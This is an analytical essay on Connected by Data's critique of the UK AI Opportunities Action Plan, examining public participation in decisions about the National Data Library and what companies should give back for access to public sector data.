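# Connected by Data's critique of the UK AI Opportunities Action Plan

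## The Action Plan, the National Data Library and Connected by Data

The AI Opportunities Action Plan makes 50 recommendations to the UK government on how to develop and use artificial intelligence. The technology entrepreneur Matt Clifford wrote it, and the government published it on 13 January 2025. Seven of the recommendations deal mainly with data. The government tied six of those to the National Data Library, through which it plans to make public sector data available to researchers, public services and businesses. Public sector data ranges from maps and statistics to records about people's health, schooling, income and benefits. Connected by Data, a small non-profit that campaigns for communities to have a say over data and AI, criticised the Action Plan for giving the public no real part in deciding how government uses this data.

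### Who asked for the Action Plan, and what for

Labour won the general election of July 2024. On 26 July Peter Kyle, the new Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology, commissioned the Action Plan and put Clifford in charge of it. Clifford already chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a public funder of high-risk research. According to the UK government's press release, *AI expert to lead Action Plan to ensure UK reaps the benefits*, he had until September to deliver the plan. In the release he promised to engage "key figures across industry and civil society" (civil society means charities, unions, campaign groups and other organisations that belong to neither government nor business).

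The terms of reference in the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2024) list the evidence Clifford was to consider: academic and business research, and interviews with experts from industry, academia, government, regulators and civil society. They do not provide for hearing from members of the public. The government did issue a call for input, which organisations answered. One response, the Open Data Institute's *The ODI's input to the AI Action Plan*, deals mostly with the National Data Library. The terms also required Clifford to produce a plan to grow the AI sector and spread the use of AI. They included data as one of several "enablers", alongside infrastructure, procurement and regulation.

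The UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025) has three goals. The first is to invest in the foundations of AI, by which Clifford means computing power, data, skilled people and regulation. The second is to get AI into use across the economy, with the public sector piloting products quickly and scaling up the ones that work. The third is to make the UK "an AI maker, not an AI taker", with British companies among those building the most advanced systems. Clifford also asks ministers to judge every element of the plan by whether it benefits people and organisations trying to do new and ambitious things in the UK.

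### What the government accepted

Sources differ on whether the government accepted all 50 of the plan's recommendations. Starmer (2025), in *PM speech on AI Opportunities Action Plan*, promised to take them all forward, and *The UK AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), a briefing by the law firm Osborne Clarke, reported that the government had accepted them all. The UK government's official reply, *AI Opportunities Action Plan: government response* (2025), is a separate paper with the same date as the plan. Its table marks 47 recommendations "Agree" and two "Partially agree", one on a training dataset of British media and one on visas for graduates. Recommendation 24, on the copyright rules for text and data mining (the automated analysis of large bodies of work, including to train AI), has neither label, only a note that the government has launched a consultation.

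So 47 is the right figure for full acceptance, but "Agree" covers a wide range of commitment. In response to recommendation 4, which proposed zones with faster planning approval for data centres, the government named its first site. Recommendations 7 to 12 concern data, and the government gave the same answer to all six: the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) would "explore" ways to act on the recommendation while it developed its plans for the library and wider data access. The government had agreed that public sector data should be used for AI but had decided almost nothing about how, with further details to follow by summer 2025.

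### The recommendations on data

Clifford argues that AI developers need high-quality data, which is scarce, and that the most valuable kind is data that current models have not yet trained on. Public bodies may hold a good deal of it. He wants the government to open up public and private datasets "responsibly", both for British start-ups and researchers to use and to attract talent and capital from abroad. He adds that, as it does so, the government must learn what its data is worth and keep the public's trust. He then makes seven recommendations.

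- Recommendation 7: rapidly identify at least five high-impact public datasets to make available to AI researchers and innovators. The choice should weigh economic and social value along with public trust, national security, privacy, ethics and data protection. For highly sensitive data, Clifford suggests synthetic versions, meaning artificial records that imitate the patterns in the real ones. He also asks for careful valuation, since the datasets are "a public asset".
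- Recommendation 8: decide strategically what data to collect, instead of only releasing what already exists. The National Data Library could build on UK Biobank, a large store of health data for research, and should run open calls in which researchers and industry propose new datasets.
- Recommendation 9: publish guidelines for releasing open government datasets in forms that AI developers can use.
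- Recommendation 10: offer computing power and access to proprietary datasets as a package to researchers and start-ups that set up in the UK.
- Recommendation 11: build the infrastructure for collecting public sector data, and pay for new high-value datasets that meet the needs of the public sector, academia and start-ups.
- Recommendation 12: reward researchers and companies for curating and opening up private datasets, for instance through the system that grades university research.
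- Recommendation 13: assemble a training dataset of British media, cleared for copyright, to license internationally. Possible partners include the National Archives, the Natural History Museum, the British Library and the BBC.

Clifford did not name the five datasets in recommendation 7, so readers in January 2025 could not tell whether he meant weather records or medical ones. Recommendation 50, the last and most ambitious, also involves data. It calls for a new unit, UK Sovereign AI, to make deals with frontier AI companies, partly by offering them "responsible access to the most valuable UK-owned data sets". The government agreed and said it would explore making such data available to partner companies in coordination with the National Data Library.

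### The National Data Library in January 2025

Labour promised the library before the Action Plan existed, in one sentence of its 2024 manifesto, which O'Malley quotes in *Nobody knows what the National Data Library is (not even the government)*. The library would "bring together existing research programmes and help deliver data-driven public services", with strong safeguards and benefits for all of the public. During the campaign, Kyle presented it as a way to give scientists and academics better access to public sector data. Decision Marketing's *Labour vows to put tech and AI at the heart of economy* reported this and traced the idea to the think tank Onward, which also meant it for start-ups building AI models. By September 2024, Kyle, now a minister, was telling the House of Commons that the library would serve the public good, economic growth, new jobs and AI-powered public services.

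O'Malley, who writes a newsletter on politics and technology, spent a couple of months asking people who should have known what the National Data Library was. They didn't know, and DSIT did not reply to his email. He found several incompatible models. Onward wanted a body that would acquire datasets from across the public sector, such as anonymised NHS scans, and clean them up for training AI. Emma Gordon, the director of Administrative Data Research UK, which helps academics access government data, wanted secure settings in which researchers could analyse records. London's chief digital officer, Theo Blackwell, was building a city library in which every organisation keeps its own data and a central catalogue lists where to find it. The choice matters to anyone whose records are involved, because a catalogue leaves the data where it is, while a collection cleaned up for training AI is meant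 for developers to use.

It was also undecided who would have access to the library. On 8 October 2024, DSIT and the Government Office for Science asked 12 experts what the library should do. The notes from that discussion, in the Government Office for Science's *National Data Library* (2025), list businesses, researchers, civil society and the public as possible users. The experts urged the government to define the library's key users, start with small uses that would earn trust, and find out what the public regards as a public benefit. The notes include a warning that they are not government policy.

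The government's formal response of January 2025 gave the National Data Library one short paragraph. It said the library would support AI research and innovation, with strong privacy safeguards, and that details would come "in due course". Starmer was more enthusiastic that day, telling investors and entrepreneurs, "You have asked for a gold standard data access regime," and offering them the library in response. The manifesto had linked the library to research programmes and public services, but Starmer was now promoting it to people who build AI businesses. Two months later, Connected by Data's founder, Tennison (2025), wrote in *The National Data Library and public benefit* that the library's precise form was "yet to be seen".

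### Connected by Data

Jeni Tennison is a former chief executive of the Open Data Institute, according to her Connected by Data profile, *Jeni Tennison*. She left the institute at the end of 2021 and started Connected by Data in March 2022 on a fellowship from the Shuttleworth Foundation. In Connected by Data's *Annual Report 2022-23*, she wrote that many academics and think tanks were arguing for more public participation in decisions about data, but no one was campaigning to make it happen.

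Her case for it starts from the fact that information about one person usually carries information about others. *Connected by data* (Tennison, 2022) gives the example of the Facebook and Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which one person filling in a quiz exposed the data of friends and relatives. She argues that individual consent cannot deal with this, because the person who consents is not the only one affected, and because people often have no real choice about the services they use. She concludes that communities should decide together. This would require a more persuasive public story about data, practical methods for making collective decisions, and legal duties on organisations to use those methods and act on the results.

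The organisation is tiny compared with the departments and companies it tries to influence. Its income was £446,000 in 2024–25, about four-fifths of it from grants, according to Connected by Data's *Annual Report 2024–25*. Its four core staff were all part-time by the following year. Tennison gave it a maximum life of three to five years at the outset, and it closes in 2027. Tennison (2026) explains in *Why we're winding up in 2027* that she expected the problem she saw in 2021 to have changed by 2026, and thought that a fixed end would free the organisation from chasing money and credit. However, some funders turned it down because it would not be around to build on the work.

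Connected by Data gets much of its reach from the Data and AI Civil Society Network, which it convenes. The network had more than 40 member organisations in its early days, according to Connected by Data's *Annual Report 2023–24*, and by March 2026 its Signal group had almost 150 members. They include trade unions, Big Brother Watch, the Open Rights Group, the Church of England and the consumer body Which?. Connected by Data credits the network with helping to stop the last government's Data Protection and Digital Information Bill. That is hard to verify, since Computer Weekly attributed the Bill's failure to the dissolution of Parliament for the election. In the month the Action Plan was published, Connected by Data's *Data Policy Digest* announced that the grant behind the network's activity had run out and that a bid for more funding had failed.

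Officials found the network useful as a single point of contact with civil society. Macaulay (2024), who runs the organisation's operations, mentions in *Weeknotes* that DSIT's National Data Library team was due to speak to the network at the start of October 2024. The network also hosted "the government appointee" charged with producing the Action Plan, who must be Clifford. The annual report that mentions his visit doesn't date it, so it isn't evidence that the network saw or changed a draft.

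On 1 October 2024, DSIT named Tennison to a panel of 12 that would help design the government's new "digital centre", the part of DSIT that leads on technology across public services (UK government, *Tech experts to shape government digital vision to drive innovation*). A minister later said in an answer published by UK Parliament (2025) that the panel's job was to advise, test ideas and "constructively challenge our thinking". In *Digital Centre of Government*, Tennison (2024) told readers that her views were not necessarily DSIT's. Connected by Data also ran a workshop with the National Data Library team in December 2024, a month before the Action Plan came out.

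These ties are relevant to assessing the critique. Connected by Data was in regular contact with the officials concerned, so it knew their interests. It also runs commissioned public involvement exercises, so it stood to gain if the government took its advice.

### Four ways to involve the public

Much of the dispute turns on what counts as involving people, and officials and campaigners use the words loosely. Four terms need fixing.

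Attitude research uses surveys, interviews and focus groups to find out what people think, without giving them a part in the decision. In 2024 the Department for Education did a study of this kind on parents' and pupils' views of AI in education. In a post for Connected by Data, Tennison welcomed the study and wanted future exercises to include teachers and other workers.

In a consultation, a public body invites comments on a proposal and then decides alone. The government opened one on copyright and AI on 17 December 2024, as Taylor Wessing's *UK government's AI SWOT analysis is heavily in favour of AI opportunities* (2025) notes. This consultation serves in place of an answer to Clifford's recommendation 24.

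In deliberation, a varied group of people learns about an issue, discusses it and makes recommendations. Connected by Data organised a People's Panel on AI in November 2023, alongside the UK's AI Safety Summit, and picked its members by lottery. The members called for a continuing national conversation about AI. Tennison complained in 2022 that such methods "lack teeth", because an organisation can hold a citizens' jury and then ignore its recommendations.

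Public participation means involving members of the public in a decision so that their contribution can change it. In autumn 2025, more than 1,000 students in 23 schools and other settings discussed generative AI in education, using materials Connected by Data had developed, and voted on statements about it. The Department for Education published updated safety standards for AI products in January 2026. Connected by Data's *Annual Report 2025–26* quotes the department's head of AI alignment as saying that the students' views "directly informed" the standards. The People's Panel had also deliberated, but in the students' case a department still had a decision to make and used their views.

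## What the critique says and whether its argument holds

The text of Connected by Data's January 2025 response to the Action Plan could not be found, and the organisation's annual report on that year's work does not mention one. In August 2024, while Clifford was still preparing the plan, the organisation set out its position in a briefing for MPs and a blog post by Tennison. Together they contain an argument that applies directly to the finished plan.

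### The argument before the plan

Connected by Data wrote the briefing, *Technology in Public Services* (2024), for a House of Commons debate on 2 September. The organisation shared the government's aims of using new technologies to improve public services and help the economy grow. It wanted ministers to do this in partnership with public servants, civil society and the public, who would help identify where technology is and isn't acceptable. On data, it asked the government to "build public voice into governance structures and processes", because somebody has to make "tricky, value-laden decisions" about when collecting, using and sharing data benefits the public. It also wanted civil society groups to have the legal rights, money and information they need to spot harm early.

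In the blog post *Prioritising AI*, Tennison asked who should choose what the public sector uses AI for. She noted that DSIT had asked Clifford to identify the biggest opportunities. She complained that values had dropped out of the discussion because policymakers were "listening to a narrow set of voices" and wrongly regarded AI as neutral. She thought that including civil society would provide some balance, and that public deliberation could provide it more permanently.

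Connected by Data had already criticised the previous government on similar grounds. Its *AI white paper 2023* called that government's proposals for regulating AI "unbalanced, narrow and technocratic", partly because they neglected civil society's role in holding public bodies to account. The organisation has been consistent, but this also means it was likely to find the same fault in any AI policy, which is a good reason to check the charge against Clifford's text.

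Set out in steps, the argument runs:

- Decisions about public sector data involve value judgements, which experts cannot settle by expertise alone.
- The people whom those decisions affect have a claim to take part in them.
- Taking part leads to better decisions and earns public trust.
- The Action Plan gives the public no such part.

The claim about the Action Plan is the easiest to check.

### What the plan gives the public

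Clifford mentions trust several times in the plan. Public trust is one of the criteria for choosing the five datasets in recommendation 7. In the part on regulation, he writes that government must protect citizens from the most significant risks of AI and foster trust, "particularly considering the interests of marginalised groups". In recommendation 29, he calls for investment in tools that check whether AI systems work as intended, which he expects to increase trust and adoption.

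In all these passages, trust is something for the government to preserve or build. Clifford doesn't explain how officials would learn what people are willing to trust them with. He recommends no panel, consultation or survey on the use of public sector data. He never mentions civil society, although he had promised on taking the job to engage with it and had visited Connected by Data's network. The only interviews in his footnotes are with business leaders.

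Clifford does invite groups other than the public into decisions. He wants the National Data Library to take proposals for new datasets from researchers and industry, and universities to develop courses "co-designed with industry". He says officials should engage business leaders and "co-design targeted interventions" to spread AI in their sectors, and should form two-way partnerships with AI vendors so that each side can influence the other's plans. All of this would count as public participation if it involved members of the public. Clifford comes closest to that in his proposal for data centre zones, where he wants the government to work with "local regions" to secure their buy-in.

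In its formal response, the government did little to fill the gap. It promised to use public sector data "responsibly, securely and ethically". It went beyond Clifford's recommendations on skills by bringing in trade unions to help assess what the country needs, but made no similar addition to his recommendations on data.

So the charge accurately describes the text, but how much it matters is less clear. Ministers had asked Clifford for a plan to grow the AI sector, and he left DSIT to run the library, which it remained free to do with public involvement. The department had co-hosted a workshop on public involvement a month earlier. In its announcement of the event, Connected by Data argued that public trust requires "meaningful participation" as well as good governance and communication. According to its annual report, Connected by Data also got a commitment to continuous engagement with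 civil society into DSIT's *Blueprint for modern digital government*.

The omission still had a practical effect. The government listed each of Clifford's 50 recommendations in a table, usually with a deadline, and a new AI Opportunities Unit in DSIT would report to the Secretary of State on progress. Public involvement was not in the table, so the unit had nothing to report on it.

### Other reactions to the plan

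Most organisations that responded publicly welcomed the plan and asked for more of what they already wanted. techUK, the technology industry's trade body, "strongly welcomes" the plan in *The UK's AI moment* but finds gaps in semiconductor supply, computing timelines and visa reform. In the Royal Academy of Engineering's *Academy President responds to AI Opportunities Action Plan*, Sir John Lazar asked that the library and the new computing capacity serve small AI companies and deliver value to the public. The Charity AI Task Force's *Response to the AI Opportunities Action Plan* offered the government civil society's help in keeping AI ethical and said charities could strengthen the plan's ambitions for growth. The task force was asking for charities to help carry out the plan, which is different from giving the public a say over its data.

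The Open Data Institute came closest to Connected by Data's view. *Can the AI Opportunities Action Plan deliver*, its first response, largely welcomed the plan because it broadly matched the institute's own vision for the library, but also listed gaps. In a separate piece on the library, the institute said it had consistently argued for "meaningful public participation" in governing public sector data. Tennison used to run the institute, so the two views are not entirely independent. Still, the institute's position shows that an organisation can be enthusiastic about the library and also want the public involved in running it.

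### Where values come in

Recommendation 7 is a good test of whether decisions about data really involve value judgements. Suppose hospital scans would be worth far more to AI developers than weather records, but would expose patients to some risk of being identified. An economist can estimate the gain and a security specialist the risk, but neither can tell a minister how much risk is acceptable for how much gain. Clifford comes close to conceding this when he asks officials to consider value, trust and privacy together.

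Tennison was especially wary of settling priorities with economic models, which she described as "multiplying big numbers together to come out with a really big number". Clifford uses a number of this kind in the Action Plan when he writes that AI adoption could add £400 billion to the UK economy by 2030. He cites *Google's Impact in the UK 2023*, a report by the consultancy Public First. Even if the estimate is right, it can't show which uses of AI are worth having. Tennison would keep the models but build them with people who see the world differently, so that everyone could try out different assumptions.

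However, many decisions about data are technical. Recommendation 9, on guidelines for releasing open data in usable forms, hardly needs a citizens' panel. The argument works for choosing which datasets to open, to whom and for what purposes, and it would be more persuasive if Connected by Data distinguished these choices from technical ones.

Tennison's argument that the public should help to decide is also in tension with the outcomes she expects. She writes in her post that a policy centred on humanity and relationships would mean fewer chatbots, less automated detection of benefit fraud and less facial recognition. Many voters might want more fraud detection, so she has to be ready for the possibility that the public may disagree with her.

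### The mandate of an elected government

Connected by Data's *Public sector* argues that there is a "democratic imperative" to give the public a powerful say in how the government adopts data and AI, because the public sector holds some of the most sensitive data about people and makes decisions that can change their lives. A minister could reply that Labour had just won an election with the National Data Library in its manifesto, and that ministers, unlike members of a citizens' panel, answer to Parliament and can be voted out.

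Tennison accepts part of this. She considers the government's five missions, its headline goals for the parliament, a good starting point because voters had endorsed them, and she wants AI to serve them. But the manifesto's one sentence on the library didn't mention offering the most valuable public datasets to frontier AI companies, an idea Clifford raises in recommendation 50. Tennison (2025) pointed out in March that the two documents differ on what the library is for, with the Action Plan concentrating on innovation. Voters also couldn't have had a view in July 2024 on five datasets that Clifford still hadn't named six months later.

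Elections are also a poor way to protect people who have more at stake than most. A system for detecting benefit fraud matters far more to people who claim benefits than to those who don't, and claimants can easily be outvoted. Asking claimants directly is one way to find out how it would affect them.

The appeal to a mandate works against the idea of communities deciding in place of ministers. Tennison came close to that idea in 2022, when she called for legal duties to act on the results of collective decisions. Under the weaker proposal in the August 2024 briefing, public voice would "help make" decisions, which leaves ministers with the final word as long as they haven't already made up their minds.

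### Better decisions, and the time they take

Tennison argues that designing systems with public sector workers, civil society and the public "can prevent costly mistakes". She adds that the same people will often be the first to notice when a running system goes wrong. The briefing lists four scandals over automated accusations of fraud, in Britain, Australia, the Netherlands and Michigan. In Britain's Horizon affair, the Post Office prosecuted sub-postmasters on the evidence of faulty accounting software, even though many had reported problems with it.

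Horizon is strong evidence for listening to the people who use a system, but much weaker evidence for involving the general public in choosing datasets, which happens earlier and requires different knowledge. In its 2024–25 annual report, Connected by Data itself describes public participation in the public sector's use of data and AI as "immature" and admits that good case studies are difficult to find.

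Participation also takes time, and the plan's supporters think there is little to spare. Clifford thinks underinvesting in AI is much riskier than overinvesting. techUK wrote that success "depends on swift and coordinated action". The Tony Blair Institute's *Governing in the Age of AI* estimates that spending an initial £200 million on linking data for the library could bring £1 billion in benefits, rising to as much as £13 billion a year at full scale. At that top rate, each month's delay in completing the library would cost about £1 billion.

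But the Tony Blair Institute also warned that large government IT projects had often lacked public legitimacy. According to Connected by Data, the institute's report on the library recommended public engagement and citizen participation to build trust. So one of the strongest advocates of speed saw participation as part of getting the library built.

The government's timetable weakens the objection further. DSIT had until summer 2025 to publish details of the library, and in those months it could have asked a panel to help set the rules for access without holding anything up. The briefing doesn't ask for a panel for every dataset, which might have caused delays.

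### Trust and the GP records

The best-known British example of lost trust in public data is a 2021 plan by the NHS in England to collect patients' GP records in a central database for planning and research. Patients who objected had to opt out. After doctors and privacy campaigners protested, the government postponed the collection and then put it on hold.

Connected by Data's briefing blames this "GP data grab" for 1.5 million people opting out of having their data used. The only source it links for the case is Wikipedia's article on the programme, so the figure is best treated as approximate. Besides shrinking the dataset, opt-outs on that scale can distort researchers' picture of the population if the people who leave are older, sicker or poorer than those who stay.

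The case shows that a government can lose access to data by mishandling the public. It is harder to say whether participation would have prevented the loss. Better communication, such as a clear letter to every patient and more time to respond, might have been enough without giving anyone a part in the decision. Patients could only accept the terms or leave, and participation could have given them a chance to change the scheme. A panel that met before the NHS had fixed the terms might have found out which ones would persuade people to stay.

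Research cited in the briefing suggests that terms do matter, since most people accept the use of public data for the common good, with safeguards, but resist its use for private profit. The briefing also mentions a survey in which over half of people did not trust central or local government to keep their data safe. Participation would not help much with that problem, because protecting data from leaks requires good security.

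Trust gained in a meeting doesn't spread by itself, either. Twenty people may spend a weekend learning about the library and come away reassured without the rest of the country ever hearing about it. They may also come away more worried, which would be useful to a government that wanted to know where the limits were but unwelcome to one that had organised the event to win support.

### Small panels and box-ticking

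Panels are usually small. In 2024–25 Connected by Data ran one for the research programme Public Voices in AI. Its six members were chosen for their varied past experience of public engagement on AI, so they were not a representative sample of the public. Selection by lottery helps, but people who accept the invitation may still differ from those who decline. Consulting civil society doesn't solve the problem, because charities and campaign groups speak for their causes and the public didn't elect them.

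Panels are better at uncovering reasons than at measuring how many people hold them. Tennison says that deliberation can "surface what matters to real people", and a survey can then test how widely others agree. When separate groups keep giving similar answers, the answers are also less likely to depend on who happened to turn up. *Refreshing the UK's strategic approach to AI*, a policy brief from ai@cam at the University of Cambridge, refers to almost a decade of evidence on what people want from AI. In public dialogues, people consistently ask for technologies that address shared problems such as health and prosperity.

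But this evidence is awkward for Connected by Data, because if officials have had consistent answers for years, it isn't obvious why they need another panel. ai@cam complains that neither technology nor policy has been well connected to social need in that time, which suggests that the government had plenty of public views but no obligation to act on them. More engagement on the same terms could become box-ticking, where a department consults the public and then carries on as planned.

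Connected by Data knows that organisations can ignore a citizens' jury, as Tennison complained in 2022. A post in Connected by Data's *Behind the scenes* contrasts "thin" involvement, which collects people's surface reactions, with "thick" involvement, which demands careful and difficult thought, and concludes that both are needed. But a group can think carefully for weeks about a question that ministers have already settled. The department would protect against this better by consulting people before it decides and committing in advance to explain why it rejects any recommendation.

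The August briefing calls for public voice in "governance structures" but doesn't specify which bodies members of the public would join or what powers they would have there. If Clifford had added a fifty-first recommendation, to engage the public on the National Data Library, DSIT could have carried it out in full without changing any decision about data.

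## What companies should give in return for public data

Officials have not yet decided what companies must do in return for using public sector data, so members of the public could still change the outcome. Jeni Tennison calls this the question of fair exchange and wrote a policy brief about it for the Bennett School of Public Policy at the University of Cambridge. The brief came out on 17 March 2025, two months after Connected by Data's response to the Action Plan. It is Tennison's own work and isn't evidence of what that response contained.

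### The options in Tennison's brief

Tennison (2025), in *What is a fair exchange for access to public data?*, groups the aims for the library into three: improving public services, supporting research and policymaking, and supplying large datasets to train AI. Companies have a part in all three. They develop most AI, pharmaceutical firms do research with health data, and contractors help to run public services. Tennison sees good reasons to give them access, since the public sector can't make full use of its data alone.

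Tennison thinks strong rules on access can deal with some people's fears that insurers or employers will get hold of their records, and others' fears that someone will use the data for harmful purposes such as race science. She separates these fears from the complaint that companies, especially foreign ones, will make unfair profits from public data. Rules on access don't answer that complaint, because a company can obey every privacy rule and still keep all the money.

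The obvious remedy is to charge for access, but Tennison sees problems with it. The right price is hard to set, and a fee keeps out start-ups with little cash. People may also conclude that the government is selling their data and will relax privacy controls to sell more. She considers five other ways to get money back:

- Discounts: the public sector pays less for products that companies make with its data. This would be difficult to administer and enforce.
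- Royalties: the public sector takes a percentage of what companies charge for those products. Enforcement is just as difficult, but royalties apply to more companies.
- Equity: the public sector takes shares in start-ups that use the data, which could pay off in the long term.
- Levies: businesses that use public data pay a special tax. Tennison expects the revenue to be predictable and thinks a levy could encourage companies to use the data.
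- General taxation: ordinary taxes fund the data infrastructure. The public can't easily see a link between the data and the return.

Discounts and royalties are hard to enforce because someone has to trace a product back to the data. If a company trains a model on ten thousand sources, including a set of public maps, there is no agreed way to work out how much of the price is due to the maps. Equity avoids that problem, but many start-ups fail, and equity doesn't suit a large foreign company. A levy requires a list of who uses the data, which the government won't have if anyone can download it.

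Companies could also give something other than money. Tennison borrows from the economist Mariana Mazzucato, who wants governments that invest in businesses to require things in return, such as affordable prices or good working conditions. Tennison regards access to public data as one such investment. A company might have to return a cleaned-up version of the dataset, share data of its own, or provide computing power to public bodies, academics, charities and start-ups. Returning cleaned-up data looks like the easiest condition to check, and it benefits every later user. Sharing the company's own data is riskier, because it may include personal information that somebody could misuse.

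Tennison judges the options against five goals. The arrangement should encourage companies to use the data, recover some of the public's costs, help smaller British businesses, serve social aims such as net zero, and earn public trust. She recommends a flexible framework that fits the return to the type of data and company. It should be easy to understand, but it shouldn't tie money to data so directly that public bodies share too much in order to earn more.

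That balance is the hardest part of her proposal. A fee is visible to everyone, but it gives the body holding the data a reason to sell. However, the experts at the Government Office for Science discussion in October 2024 warned that preparing data takes time and money, and wanted departments to be compensated. A payment that covers only those costs might address both concerns, but there is little evidence. Tennison wrote in *What do public attitudes to AI in education teach us about technology* (September 2024) that she knew of no serious attempt to explore how different approaches would affect innovation or public trust.

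In her summary of the brief, she calls for "strong public accountability and oversight" but doesn't say who should set the terms. Choosing between more income for public services and cheaper access for start-ups is a value judgement, so her general argument for participation should apply here too.

### What people think about companies and profit

DSIT was collecting its own evidence in the weeks before the brief appeared. Ipsos' *National Data Library Report* (2026) drew on ten online focus groups and ten telephone interviews, held between 11 February and 5 March 2025 with 79 people in total. Four of the two-hour focus groups were in England, and two each were in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. The interviews were with digitally excluded people, whom online groups would have missed. The government published the results on 15 April 2026.

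Ipsos described the library as a catalogue that would connect authorised users with the bodies holding data, then discussed three hypothetical cases. In the first, the government would license detailed maps to technology companies. In the second, it would let its own analysts use linked and anonymised records on health and social security. In the third, it would share educational data with companies building tools to mark pupils' work.

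Participants were much more comfortable with public bodies having access than with companies. Ipsos found "significant opposition and wariness" towards private companies, which people assumed would misuse data for profit. Participants tentatively accepted access by universities and charities. A few thought company access might benefit the economy, though distrust often outweighed this. Yet some thought the government could sell anonymised data and spend the money on public services or the library itself. Tennison's worry that charging looks like selling people's data may therefore be overstated, at least for anonymised data.

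People wanted strict safeguards. They preferred anonymised or aggregate data, and asked for vetting of users, regular audits and an independent regulator. Many wanted to be able to opt in or out, though they gave little thought to how that would work. They also expected the government to keep consulting them as the library developed. Ipsos concluded that it may be valuable to involve the public in designing the library, including in difficult trade-offs such as opt-outs.

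A study of 79 people can't show how the country would divide on company access, and Ipsos warns readers not to treat the findings as statistically representative. Participants also kept returning to the idea of one central database after moderators had told them otherwise, so some of their hostility was towards a kind of library that had not been proposed to them. A bigger gap is that the focus group guide covers who should have access and under what rules, but has no question about what a company should pay or give back.

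DSIT and the Department for Education commissioned *Research on public attitudes towards the use of AI in education* (2024), for which 72 parents and 36 pupils aged 11 to 18 in Birmingham, Bristol and Newcastle each spent four to six hours on the subject in February and March that year. They were generally comfortable with companies using pupils' work to improve AI tools, but wanted the work to be anonymous and thought that parents or pupils should have to agree first.

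They accepted that companies would profit, but didn't think companies should keep all the profits. Almost all wanted a share to go to schools, and they suggested a minimum. Many wanted to spend the money on AI tools for schools that couldn't afford them, while few wanted to pay schools according to how much data each supplied. They generally accepted companies using the data for other educational products, but not for anything else.

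These answers are more specific than the ones Ipsos got, perhaps because people had more time and only one case to consider. Tennison had doubts about the method, though. Parts of the report made her wonder whether facilitators had challenged people's concerns in order to change their minds. Participants watched six speakers on video and couldn't question them. Three of the speakers worked for the government, including one minister, and a fourth worked for the AI company Faculty.

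The Department for Education released the research as part of its announcement of a £4 million dataset for building AI tools, including ones that mark schoolwork. In September 2024 it also launched a Content Store for education technology companies. The government's January 2026 progress update on the library gives lesson plans, assessment materials and learning objectives as examples of what the store holds, all of which are less sensitive than children's essays.

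### If a company asks for pupils' essays

Suppose a company wants half a million marked essays from English schools to train a product that marks homework. It also wants to keep a copy indefinitely and use it for other products.

If ministers set the terms, the company negotiates only once. Ministers can offer essays from the whole country, so they are in a strong position to demand a discount for every state school, or perhaps 5% of sales. On sales of £10 million a year, 5% would be £500,000, or less than £25 for each of England's more than 20,000 state schools. That is a practical reason to concentrate the money on schools with less, as some parents and pupils wanted. But ministers also want economic growth, and might settle for a promise of new jobs. Parents may also distrust any deal that gives central government a store of children's work. In the 2024 research, parents of children with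 special educational needs feared that other departments would see their records and reduce their benefits.

Parents and pupils trusted schools more than any other institution, and participants wanted schools to have the final say. A head teacher could refuse to share any work with the company, or share homework but not coursework. However, a single school has little bargaining power and may have nobody who can judge the contract. Tennison still prefers local decisions, provided that schools get much more support, for instance from local authorities and academy trusts. She compares schools with GPs, who can use access to patient data as leverage with the NHS because the British Medical Association gives them collective power. Local decisions could also make the product worse. If only some schools agree, the company will train its software only on their pupils' essays, and the software may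 mark other children less fairly.

A public panel of parents, pupils and teachers might care more about how the company uses the essays than about the price. Going by the 2024 research, it would ban names and dates of birth, require permission, rule out uses unrelated to education and reserve some of the profit for schools. The company could not keep a copy to use as it liked. Students in Connected by Data's *Generative AI in Education* ask for a part in decisions about AI, although Connected by Data has an interest in that result. But a panel can't negotiate a contract or check that the company keeps to it. It might also set terms that no company would accept, leaving schools with neither the money nor the product.

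It would be sensible for a panel to set the conditions before talks begin and for ministers to negotiate and enforce the deal. Any school could decline to take part. Dividing the work this way would be slower than leaving everything to ministers, but one panel could set conditions for all similar requests.

### The case against charges and conditions

A start-up with two founders and no income might get its data elsewhere rather than accept terms like these. Every condition takes time to negotiate and then to comply with, and a large company can spare that time more easily. Terms meant to stop big technology companies from exploiting public data could leave those companies as its only users. The benefits of free access can also far exceed its cost. The Tony Blair Institute's report on the library, written with The Entrepreneurs Network, cites open address data in Denmark, whose benefits were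 31 times the cost. Addresses are much less sensitive than school or medical records, though, so the Danish result is weak evidence about those.

The institute emphasises that researchers can spend months getting permission to use datasets very similar to ones they already have. It wants a single committee to replace the departments' separate ones and, within two years, to process every request in two weeks. A "Reader Pass" would let trusted users move between similar datasets without applying again, and people who misused data could lose the pass and go on a register of offenders. Departments would keep their own data, and the library would link it securely. An Act of Parliament would eventually turn the library into an arm's-length body, to protect it from changes of government.

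The institute would still charge for some data. Government users would pay nothing, and open data would be free to everyone. For other data, large companies would pay the most, while academics and small organisations would get discounts. The fees would cover the library's costs without making a profit. The institute would also consider charging royalties when the data contributes significantly to inventions licensed abroad, as long as the royalties brought in more than they cost to collect.

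Tennison and the institute agree on much of this. Both want to protect small companies, and both see that royalties could be more trouble than they are worth. The institute also insists that the library should not be a marketplace for government data, and it wants the public to help shape the commercial model. But the institute mainly wants the return to pay for the library, whereas Tennison also wants it to serve social aims and is more willing to look beyond fees. Her approach would mean more work for officials, who might have to check whether a company had improved its working conditions. A sliding scale of fees is easier to run and answers most of the objection about start-ups, but it does not by itself send a share of the profits to schools, as some parents want.

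The existing library raises few of these questions. *The National Data Library* (Lanman and Panayotova, 2026) describes a website that links to public bodies' open data but doesn't hold it. According to a minister's answer in UK Parliament's *Research* (2026), companies can download most of the data without approval. In a few cases they need a licence, and the library directs them to the public body that published the data. That body sets the terms, and the government doesn't track its discussions with companies.

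Public bodies are also restricted from charging more than the marginal cost, which is the extra cost of supplying the data to one more user and is close to zero for a download. In July 2026 DSIT opened a call for evidence, *The marginal cost restriction on public sector data re-use* (2026), on whether public bodies should charge more and under what conditions. It closed on 8 September. Where the restriction applies, ministers would have to relax it before the library could charge large companies the kind of fees the Tony Blair Institute proposes.

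## How far the public has been involved in the National Data Library

### The design lab of December 2024

On 5 December 2024, five weeks before the Action Plan came out, DSIT's National Data Library team and Connected by Data held a "design lab", a workshop on involving the public. Connected by Data wanted it to explore what part the public and civil society could play in the library and its governance while officials were still designing both. The lab was invitation-only, and the announcement doesn't name the guests. According to Connected by Data's *Giving communities a powerful say in public sector data and AI projects*, the lab was part of a wider programme with public bodies, which the Mohn Westlake Foundation supported.

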